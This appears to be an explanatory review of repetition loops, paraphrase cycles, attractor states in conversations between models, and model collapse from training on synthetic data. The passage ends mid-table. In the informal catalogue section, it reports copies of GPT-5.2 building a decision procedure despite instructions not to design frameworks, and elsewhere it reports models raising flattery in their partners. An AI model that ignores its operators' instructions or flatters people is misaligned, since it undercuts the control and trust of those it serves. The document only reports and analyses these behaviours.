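Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect by feeding a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times. They compared, for instance, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy of the sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose faster and higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding produces such sentences,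 which helps explain why it loops so often.

In an example from *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of the final "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports the same effect in speech models: the more often researchers inserted the word "purple", the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

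Reinforcement can keep a model in a loop even when the program samples at random. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9 given the earlier copies, the model has only a 35% chance of repeating the whole sentence, and the loop soon ends. At 0.99 per token, the chance rises to 90%, and the model produces about nine more copies on average.

Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the input, are a likely mechanism for this repetition. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) explains that no part of this circuit depends on what the tokens mean, which would explain why repeating even a random phrase makes further repetition more likely.

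### How loops begin

Copying is a better explanation for why loops continue than for why they start. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write long reasoning before they answer. It tested them on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in only 4%. The smaller model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

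A student that had copied its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to an earlier point 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Going back, at 30%, becomes its most probable action. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable action, so the student goes back every time it reaches this choice.

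Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on a path-finding task with these probabilities. With greedy decoding, it found the goal only 5.5% of the time, whereas choosing a path at random would have found it 20% of the time. Raising the temperature broke most of the loops but didn't correct the probabilities. In a version of the task where the training examples included some wrong turns, outputs at a temperature of 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

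In this task, the probability of going back stayed roughly constant, no matter how often the model had already gone back. It climbed towards 1 only when the researchers replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop. So a very small amount of repetitive training data can produce the reinforcement. This fits the earlier explanation in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023), which found that models loop more when their training data are more repetitive. Making models ignore some of the repeated words during training greatly reduced looping.

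### Confinement to a few dimensions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, look for the cause in the model's internal state. They argue that a model starts to repeat itself when this state becomes confined to a small region with few dimensions. To test this, they treat an output as a path through space, with one point $x_i$ for each token, and calculate the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other:

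$$C(\varepsilon)=\frac{2}{t(t-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big(\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert<\varepsilon\big)\propto\varepsilon^{d}$$

The exponent $d$ is the correlation dimension. For points spread along a line, doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of close pairs, so $d$ is 1. On a flat surface the number quadruples, so $d$ is 2. If a model cycled exactly through 20 points, about one pair in 20 would coincide, so $C$ would be about 0.05 for every small $\varepsilon$ and $d$ would be zero.

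In most of the experiments, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model continued a 1,000-token passage about the philosopher Heidegger. At lower temperatures, it looped more often and its outputs had a lower dimension. Du and Tanaka-Ishii also held the entropy constant by adjusting the temperature at every step. The model still looped below a critical entropy, so a loop doesn't require entropy to fall to zero. At an entropy of 2.0, exact loops were less common, but the dimension still fell. Some of the collapsed texts repeated one sentence, changing a single word each time.

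The link between loops and low dimension is weak evidence about the cause, because an exact loop has a low dimension by definition. The dimension is also calculated from the model's next-token log-probabilities, not its internal vectors, so it measures how confined the predictions are.

A second experiment changed the internal state directly. At each step a transformer consults stored vectors from earlier tokens. Du and Tanaka-Ishii identified the directions in which some of these vectors, called values, changed most slowly from token to token, and repeatedly shrank the vectors along those directions. They counted an output as having avoided collapse if its dimension stayed above 8:

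| Setting | Avoided collapse, standard | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7, 1,000 tokens | 8% | 56% |
| Entropy held at 1.0, 1,000 tokens | 5% | 33% |
| Temperature 1.0, 4,000 tokens | 6% | 99% |

Damping the same number of randomly chosen directions worked less well, which supports the idea that the slow directions matter. Results on 60 other texts and two instruction-tuned models were consistent with this. But the measure of success was again the correlation dimension, and a higher dimension doesn't guarantee a better text. Two judging models rated only the outputs that had avoided collapse. Their ratings showed no clear difference in quality between the two methods, but one model gave both only 2 to 3 out of 10 for adding new information.

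### Fixed points, cycles and basins

Loops are easiest to define when nothing is random. Let $P$ be the rule that turns the current state into the next one. A **fixed point** is a state $T$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $P(T)=T$. A **cycle** of period $k$ is a set of $k$ states that the process visits in turn before returning to the first. The **basin** of a fixed point or cycle is the set of starting states that lead to it.

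In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue" using greedy decoding. The model alternated between "begin" and "start", a cycle of period two. Given the same sentence, Llama-3.1-8B moved to "The story commences with a prologue", then to "The narrative begins with a prologue", and alternated between those two. The original sentence is in the basin of Llama's cycle but isn't part of it.

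Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) counts fixed points in 17 models. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step it received only the last two tokens, and the program added the most probable next one. In eight models, at least 30% of the starts ended at a fixed point, a token that then repeated forever, such as a line break.

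The count is evidence against the view that training data alone cause loops. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are transformers of similar size trained on the Pile, but 43% of starts ended at a fixed point in Pythia and only 5% in GPT-Neo. Something other than the text or the number of parameters must explain the gap, though Vera Zúñiga did not identify it. These fixed points are also weak evidence about ordinary outputs, because they disappeared in four of the six models tested when the models were given 16 tokens of context instead of two.

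### Repeated paraphrasing

When a model paraphrases its own paraphrases, the state is the whole text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models do this for 15 rounds, starting from 1,000 English sentences. The versions tended to alternate between two groups of similar texts. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9, and that it "acts as a protection" in round 8.

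Wang and colleagues measured this pattern by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier:

$$\tau=1-\frac{d(T_1,T_3)+d(T_2,T_4)+\dots+d(T_{M-2},T_M)}{M-2}$$

$M$ is the number of rounds, and $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle has a $\tau$ of 1. For English sentences, the reported values of $\tau$ ranged from 0.60 for Llama3-70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o at 0.81.

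Even at the highest score, 0.60, versions two rounds apart differ by 40% on average, so the repetition isn't exact. A text that stopped changing would score 1, as would an exact two-round cycle, so $\tau$ alone can't identify a cycle. The better evidence for one is that consecutive versions differed more than versions two rounds apart.

The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four prompts, or alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Different models therefore seem to prefer similar wordings. Higher temperatures made the versions less alike but didn't remove the alternation before the text became nonsense. Other changes weakened it:

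| Change, on whole paragraphs | τ without | τ with |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for more varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms substituted in 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Words swapped in 5% | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The process was less random than its temperature of 0.6 suggests, because the model generated ten candidates in each round and the program passed on only the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random instead reduced the periodicity.

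Wang and colleagues argue that the two-step cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. The prompt asks for a different wording, so the model can't return B, and A is an obvious choice. The models' probabilities support this explanation. At first, the models gave the earlier version a low probability as a paraphrase of the later one, but after several rounds each version was about as predictable from the other. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps, as this explanation predicts.

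They found similar patterns in other tasks they describe as reversible, with scores of 0.83 for clarifying a text, 0.86 for polishing it and 0.87 for translating it back and forth. The translation score is high partly because every second version is in the same language. Making informal text formal scored lowest, at 0.65, and is also the least reversible of these tasks, because formalising the text again doesn't restore the slang. Reversibility makes it possible to return to an earlier wording, but most sentences have many good paraphrases, so the model must also be much more likely to produce a few of them than the rest.

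### Longer chains and whole paragraphs

Geng and colleagues ran longer experiments and counted only exact repeats. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. With random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, they lasted much longer. The table shows what happened when GPT-4o-mini rephrased 150 sentences from each of three sources:

| | Film scripts | Books | News |
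|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences in 50 rounds, on average | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Different sentences in 500 rounds, on average | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains with three or fewer sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Chains still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds | 67% | 66% | 76% |

So at least about two thirds of the chains had not settled into a fixed set of sentences after 450 rounds. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because changing one word counts as a new sentence in Geng and colleagues' study but barely lowers $\tau$. The sampling also differed, since Geng and colleagues passed on a random draw, while Wang and colleagues passed on the most probable of ten candidates.

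Exact repeats are rarer still in longer texts. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 paragraphs for 50 rounds each, whole paragraphs seldom recurred, although individual sentences often did. Each series of rewrites contained about 20 to 27 times as many different sentences as the original paragraph. Whole paragraphs may recur less often because all their sentences have to repeat at once. If each of five sentences independently has a 50% chance of returning to an earlier wording, all five will do so together only about 3% of the time. The absence of exact repeats is therefore weak evidence that a paragraph's wording is still changing freely.

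### The Markov-chain model

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Repeated rewriting is a Markov chain if each request contains only the instructions and the latest text. For one long output, the state has to be everything in the model's context window (the tokens it can take into account), not just the last token, because the probability of repeating a sentence depends on how many copies came before it.

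*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a Markov chain whose states are the possible contents of its context window. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, there are $V^K$ possible full windows. If every token always has a nonzero probability, the model can get from any full window to any other in $K$ steps. A finite chain has a single long-run distribution, called its stationary distribution, if every state can eventually reach every other. To approach that distribution from any starting state, the chain must also not be locked into a fixed period, as *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) notes for the simpler case of n-gram models. Both conditions hold here, so if the output could continue forever, the model would approach the same distribution $\pi$ from every prompt.

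This result may have no practical consequence. Zekri and colleagues bound the remaining difference after $n$ tokens by

$$\big|P(\text{window } j \text{ after } n \text{ tokens})-\pi_j\big|\le(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. This can't exceed one divided by the number of windows. With 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, it is at most about $10^{-4699}$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing until the output has more than $10^{4699}$ tokens. Real convergence could be faster, because this is only an upper limit on the difference.

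Temperature strongly affects how quickly a model reaches its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model with two tokens and a window of three. It reached that distribution in about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and 300 at a temperature of 1, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2.

Geng and colleagues tried to estimate the long-run distributions of their 500-round chains. They fitted a Markov chain to the first half of each run and used it to predict how often each sentence would appear in the second half. These predictions were less accurate than reusing the frequencies from the first half, and the runs had not settled into a stable pattern.

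### Alternation between two wordings

A chain with only two wordings, A and B, shows how a cycle and a single long-run distribution can coexist. Suppose that in each round the model switches to the other wording with probability 0.95 and keeps the current one with probability 0.05. The difference between the probabilities of A and B is then multiplied by 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9 every round. If the chain starts at A,

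$$P(\text{A after } n \text{ rounds})=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(-0.9)^n$$

In the long run, wordings A and B each have a probability of 50%. Until then, the more likely wording alternates from round to round, and the gap between the two probabilities shrinks as $0.9^n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. After 15 rounds the gap is still about 21 percentage points, with A at about 40% and B at about 60%. After 50 rounds it is only half a percentage point.

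The wording becomes harder to predict from the starting point as a run goes on, but the model still switches between A and B in 95% of rounds. A version matches the one two rounds earlier if the model switches in both rounds or in neither, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. If A and B had nothing in common, $\tau$ would therefore stay near 0.905 however long the run lasted. A high score over 15 rounds is compatible with both a strict cycle and random switching in which the starting point eventually stops predicting the wording.

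Sampling settings can change the result. If a single token decides between A and B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises the probability of switching from 0.95 to 0.993. After 15 rounds, the probabilities of A and B then differ by 0.80 instead of 0.21. A top-p of 0.9 removes the 5% option, so the model alternates forever. Each wording appears in half the rounds, but its probability in a given round never settles at 50%.

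With more wordings, a cut-off can also create separate long-run distributions. Suppose A and B form one pair and C and D another, with a 2% chance per round of crossing between the pairs. Without a cut-off, every chain eventually visits all four wordings. A top-p of 0.95 can remove the crossings, and the chain then stays in whichever pair it started in. The guarantee of a single long-run distribution therefore doesn't cover many of the settings people use.

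### Whether these are attractors

Under greedy decoding, a fixed point or cycle with a large basin is an attractor in the strict sense, because many starting points lead to it and the process never leaves. The term is harder to apply to a random process, because one that can reach every state will eventually leave any small set. Partly for this reason, Du and Tanaka-Ishii argue that attractors are generally not well defined for language models. They instead measure how much of the space an output explores in a limited time.

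In the two-wording example, neither A nor B is an attractor, since the model leaves each of them 95% of the time. Only the pair could be one, and testing that requires the model to be able to move to other wordings. If it has a 1% chance per round of doing so, it stays with the pair for 15 rounds 86% of the time, but for 500 rounds less than 1% of the time. A 15-round experiment would therefore usually make the pair look permanent when it isn't.

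In Geng and colleagues' longer runs, the model often returned to a small core of sentences but kept leaving it. In the chains they fitted, ten or eleven sentences on average made up an estimated 62% to 74% of the long-run distribution, and rarer sentences made up the rest. It is therefore reasonable to call the core an attractor only with a stated time span and a measured rate of leaving.

There is less evidence about the range of starting points that lead to the same cycle. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so a cycle can attract at most other wordings of the same point. Wang and colleagues found that the alternation survived when they changed 5% of the text every round, which suggests that nearby wordings do lead back to the cycle. A more direct test would start many chains from different paraphrases of one sentence and count how many end up alternating between the same two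 wordings.

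## Settled states in conversations between models

Two copies of a chat model can hold a conversation without a user. A program gives both a vague instruction, such as "You may discuss whatever you want", and passes each copy's messages to the other. Each copy sees the whole conversation, with its own messages marked as the assistant's and the other copy's as the user's.

Unlike repeated paraphrasing, a conversation can change subject, and its earlier messages remain in the input and influence later ones. The input grows with every message, so it never repeats exactly, even if both copies keep sending the same word. "Attractor" is therefore used more loosely here to mean a pattern of messages that many conversations reach and rarely leave.

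### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests that Anthropic published in May 2025. When two copies of the model talked to each other, they soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence in 90% to 100% of conversations. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model for it. In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview in Asterisk, one of the researchers recalls that basically all the conversations took this course.

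Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5%, 54 times on average. The averages for emoji are less informative. A spiral symbol averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 90% of the total.

The state also appeared when the model had a task. In automated safety tests, some of which assigned harmful tasks, about 13% of interactions reached it within 50 turns. But when two copies talking freely could end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had typically not reached the spiritual stage. That stage may therefore depend partly on the models having to continue when they would otherwise have stopped.

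The end state changed in later versions of Claude. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

| Model | How conversations ended | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | Cosmic affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of a single emoji | 66% |
| Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of a single emoji | 57% |
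| Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Topics changed too. Consciousness was the main subject in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. (The 32% for Opus 4.1 counts endings, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figures, which count themes.)

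Other companies' models can reach a similar state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that several of six models, each from a different developer, converged on spiritual bliss in 60-message conversations.

### An informal catalogue

The forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026) describes end states in many more models. Each model talked to itself for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed procedures and kept refining them, Grok drifted into strings of invented jargon, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye and then exchanged blank messages.

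Changing the topic or the instructions did not always prevent this. Two copies of GPT-5.2 that began by discussing climbing ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other. In another run, GPT-5.2 had instructions not to design systems, frameworks or decision trees. The conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the copies had built a branching decision procedure.

This evidence is informal, because it comes from only five main conversations per model and one team's reading of the transcripts. Small samples are a particular problem here. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) finds that agreement between models varies widely between conversations, although the average over many conversations follows a regular pattern.

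### Unequal pull between models

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, compared models more systematically. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one speaker supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Each model debated a copy of itself and, in separate runs, other models. Ko and Geiping embedded every message and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so that the remaining differences reflected the speakers more than the topic.

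When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together and moved into different regions for different models. The regions stayed distinct when the copies had no assigned sides, and selected runs with three different seeds returned to similar places.

Ko and Geiping also offer a separation score, which is less convincing. For model $A$ and its nearest neighbour $B$, it divides the mean squared distance between their final messages by the spread $W_A$ of $A$'s own final messages. If $\mu$ is a model's average final message, the score equals

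$$S_A=1+\frac{W_B+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation, and all the models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the formula can't give a value below 1, and two models whose final messages had the same distribution would score 2. Four of the eight reported scores were below 2.

To measure influence, Ko and Geiping compared where a model ended with a partner, $m_A$, with where it and the partner ended when each talked to itself, $s_A$ and $s_B$:

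$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means the model moved no closer to its partner's usual end point, and 1 means it went all the way. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, averaging 0.27, and pulled GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash and Nemotron much more than they pulled it. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it appears in only one of the 17 listed pairings, with another OpenAI model.

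These values probably overstate the partner's influence. The model's own end point $s_A$ appears in both brackets, so random variation in it looks like influence from the partner. If such variation accounts for a quarter of the squared distance between $s_A$ and $s_B$, $\alpha$ averages about 0.25 even when the partner has no effect. A model whose end points vary more will also seem easier to influence.

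Two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together when the models debated each other than when each debated itself. Some of this is expected because two messages from the same conversation usually address the same point. The models also moved away from the line between their two usual end points, by about 0.8 of the distance between those points, so the result was not a simple average of their styles.

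Changes in specific habits are clearer evidence that models influence their partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model, and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. In Anthropic's own tests, too, the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's exchanges with itself. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were among the models that most increased flattery in their partners.

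### Pushing a loop out of its settled state

If a conversation has settled, a small disturbance should not change it for long. Kaplanski (2026) tested this in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* by inserting text into 30-step loops of GPT-4o mini. The input to each new step was a growing transcript of the outputs (append), only the latest output (replace), or the outputs arranged as an exchange (dialogue). Kaplanski embedded and clustered the text, then checked whether a disturbed run finished in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt.

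Two undisturbed runs finished in different clusters about 35% of the time because the model samples its words at random, so the effect of an insertion has to be measured against that baseline. In append loops, half the pairs differed once the inserted text, written to fit the conversation, reached about 40 tokens. The share levelled off near 67%, so insertions raised it by at most about 32 percentage points.

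A different ending doesn't prove that the insertion moved the loop for good. Kaplanski therefore used two definitions of lasting escape. Both require the loop to change cluster straight after the insertion. Under the looser definition, it must also finish outside its original cluster, while under the stricter one it must finish in the same new cluster. The results for append loops depended heavily on how much text the model could still see:

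| Definition | Last 12,000 characters kept, 400 tokens inserted | Full history, 400 tokens | Full history, 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes outside the original cluster | 36% | About 50% | 75–80% |
| Finishes in the same new cluster | About 16% | Below 50% | 51% |

The inserted text had usually left the model's context by the end when memory was limited. With full history, the model could still read it at every step, so the higher figures don't show that the new state would persist without that text. Under the stricter definition, the share fell to 32% at 2,000 tokens, but most of that drop disappeared when the loops ran for another 50 steps.

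Replace loops seemed very easy to redirect mainly because the inserted text became the entire next state. When the model was shown the inserted text for one step but the program did not store it, only 12% to 32% of runs switched. A test that overwrites the state therefore measures the program's memory rule more than the model's stability.

### Groups of models

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, studied groups of three copies of a model with no topic or goal. Each copy had a buffer of recent messages and a searchable memory of older ones. The main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of 1,000 rounds each. Further experiments brought the total to ten models and 73 conditions.

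The groups kept using new words but stayed close to their starting point in meaning, which Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. The average embedding distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only 0.19. The normalised Vendi score of the messages within a block of rounds fell by only 0.02 between the early and late phases, so the conversations were narrow early on and became only slightly narrower by this measure.

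The difference was larger in the comparison with people. On matched topics with equal amounts of text, Reddit discussions moved 0.14 further in embedding distance than the model groups' conversations, and their normalised Vendi score was 0.31 higher. But Reddit threads can include many people with different experiences, whereas the model groups contained copies of one model.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention, including other prompts, groups of different models, larger groups and outside disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably restored coherent variety. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs less alike, but only because each degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Most conditions had just three runs per model, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected.

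Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, while the distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. That fall may partly reflect how distance was measured. At temperature 2 models often produce incoherent text, and an embedding model may give all such text similar vectors, which would make unrelated runs appear similar in meaning.

### What could cause these states

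Post-training gives an assistant a character, which may determine where its conversations settle. Differences between models and between versions of Claude fit this explanation, but versions of Claude may also differ in their pretraining, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports model-specific behaviour in 18 runs of single agents without a task, so such differences can arise without a conversation partner.

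The forum catalogue's tests of OLMo checkpoints come closer to isolating the effect of training. At one checkpoint during supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations ended up repeating the same two messages word for word. Conversations were more varied after DPO, and late in reinforcement learning four of five turned into short, meditative exchanges. The final model's conversations had no single end state. Five conversations per checkpoint are too few for firm conclusions.

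Repetition itself doesn't require tuning. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, converse from 50 different opening sentences. In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition within 25 exchanges. Each model saw only the other's latest message, so repetition doesn't require a growing history either. The difference between Kaplanski's results with limited and full memory suggests that a growing history can still make a pattern more persistent.

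Scott Alexander's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) proposes that the copies amplify a small leaning. If each copy answers warmth with slightly more warmth, a friendly greeting can eventually become rapture. A simple model makes the idea testable. Let $x_t$ be the strength of some theme in message $t$, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1}=a+g\,x_t$$

where $a$ is the model's own leaning and $g$ is how strongly it copies its partner. If $g$ is above 1, the theme grows until something else limits it. If $g$ is below 1, the theme settles at $a/(1-g)$. With an $a$ of 0.1 and a $g$ of 0.8, it settles at 0.5, five times the strength of the model's reply to a neutral message. Character and amplification can therefore work together, with character setting the leaning and copying magnifying it.

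Ko and Geiping's results on opinions fit a $g$ below 1. Copies of a model that were not assigned a side settled at that model's typical level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. Spiritual themes in Claude might behave differently, because a model may copy its partner's tone more readily than its opinions.

A lack of new information probably matters too. Without a task, the copies can react only to their own text, and the early endings in Anthropic's test suggest that Claude soon has little left to add. But outside input doesn't always keep a conversation from settling. Claude Opus 4 sometimes reached spiritual bliss during assigned tasks, and Kong and colleagues' periodic disturbances did not restore variety.

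A few experiments could separate these causes:

- **Character:** Give one base model two different kinds of post-training. If tuning determines the end state, the two versions should settle differently, and two base models with the same tuning should settle more alike.
- **Amplification:** Insert one strongly spiritual message early in a conversation, then remove it from view after the reply. With a $g$ of 0.8, only about 1% of its effect remains after 20 messages. With a $g$ of 1.05, the effect grows more than 2.6-fold.
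- **Growing context:** Run the same conversations with the full history and with only the latest message. If the history holds the pattern in place, conversations with only the latest message should escape more often.
- **Lack of new input:** Replace every tenth message with a fresh news report in some conversations, and with an equally long message from another conversation between the same models in others. If new information matters, and not just the interruption, the news reports should delay settling more.

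## What happens when models are trained on model outputs

Developers can train a model on text that an earlier model produced. This training sets the new model's weights, whereas the weights stay fixed when two copies of a model converse and read each other's outputs. If rare content disappears as each new model is trained on the outputs of the last, the process is called model collapse.

Mode collapse can occur in a single model trained only on human text. Model collapse requires retraining on an earlier model's answers. It can start even when those answers are as varied as people's, because the new model learns from only a limited sample of them. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three models' answers became more alike when the models read from a shared pool of posts, but this was not model collapse because no weights changed.

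### Losing variety by resampling

Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and a developer trains its successor on 100 sampled answers. The probability that the sample doesn't contain that answer is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

A successor that learns only the frequencies in the sample gives the missing answer a probability of zero, so no later sample can bring it back. (A real language model can sometimes produce an answer it never saw, by generalising from similar ones.)

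Samples sometimes contain too many copies of the rare answer and sometimes too few, so its average probability over many such sequences of models stays at 1%. But once its probability in a sequence reaches 0% or 100%, it stays there. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that a sequence of this kind must end with a single answer. The rare answer takes over in 1% of sequences and disappears in the other 99%.

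Variety falls at a steady average rate on the way there. Let $D_t$ be the probability that two answers from model $t$ differ. Two answers from its successor can differ only if they come from different items in the training sample. With $M$ items, that has a probability of $1-1/M$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}]=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)D_t$$

With 100 items, $D$ loses 1% per generation on average.

A bell curve shrinks at the same rate. The maximum-likelihood estimate of its variance is the average squared distance of the $n$ samples from their own mean. The samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average:

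$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2$$

If each generation fits a new curve to 100 samples from the previous one, an average of 37% of the original variance remains after 100 generations. A few unusually wide curves raise that average, and a typical sequence keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the average but doesn't prevent the collapse. In a typical sequence, the spread still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations, and Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance eventually reaches zero. The curve's centre also drifts, because each generation's error carries over to the next.

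Larger samples slow all these losses, but they don't help if the developer samples at a low temperature. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and each generation learns perfectly from unlimited text sampled from the previous one at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling at that temperature squares the ratio between the two probabilities. Each new model learns the narrower split in its weights, so the split becomes 69 to 31, then 84 to 16, then 96 to 4.

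### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125M, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated a dataset of the same size by continuing each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

Perplexity on real text, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 34 for the model trained on real articles. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained without any real text. When each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. But those models were trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, which may explain part of the difference.

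Later generations of models narrowed, writing more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also added errors, some of which the original model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails.

Some of the narrowing probably came from the method used to generate text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so it favours common text much as a low temperature does. They also tried penalising repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

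In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including a rise in test loss, the disappearance of rare content and the appearance of false content. In their view, the OPT experiment shows false content, but not an endless rise in loss or the disappearance of rare content. Perplexity rose, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. This levelling off is a fair objection to calling the models useless, but it doesn't show whether rare content survived, since average perplexity depends mostly on common text.

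*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* reports that repeated fine-tuning on model outputs reduced variety in words, sentence structure and meaning, most of all in creative tasks. The effect also depends on the kind of text. In *Learning by Surprise* (2024), after five rounds on Wikipedia text, the model gave its most likely next token a probability above 0.9 in more than half of cases, but on scientific abstracts it had not reached that level after ten rounds.

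### Replacing data or adding to it

In the derivations above, every generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that text on the web accumulates instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to it. Test loss rose with every generation when the data were replaced, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated.

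Models trained on a purely synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly, when that dataset grew to the same size as the accumulated one, so more data alone did not explain the difference.

They explained these results with a series of linear regressions, each fitted to data that the previous one generated. In round $i$ of accumulation, the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the pool. Its random errors therefore shift the fit by $1/i$ as much, and add $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. In the simplest version, the error after 100 models, as a multiple of the first model's, is:

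| Data for each new model | Error | Growth with the number of models $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 100 | $n$ |
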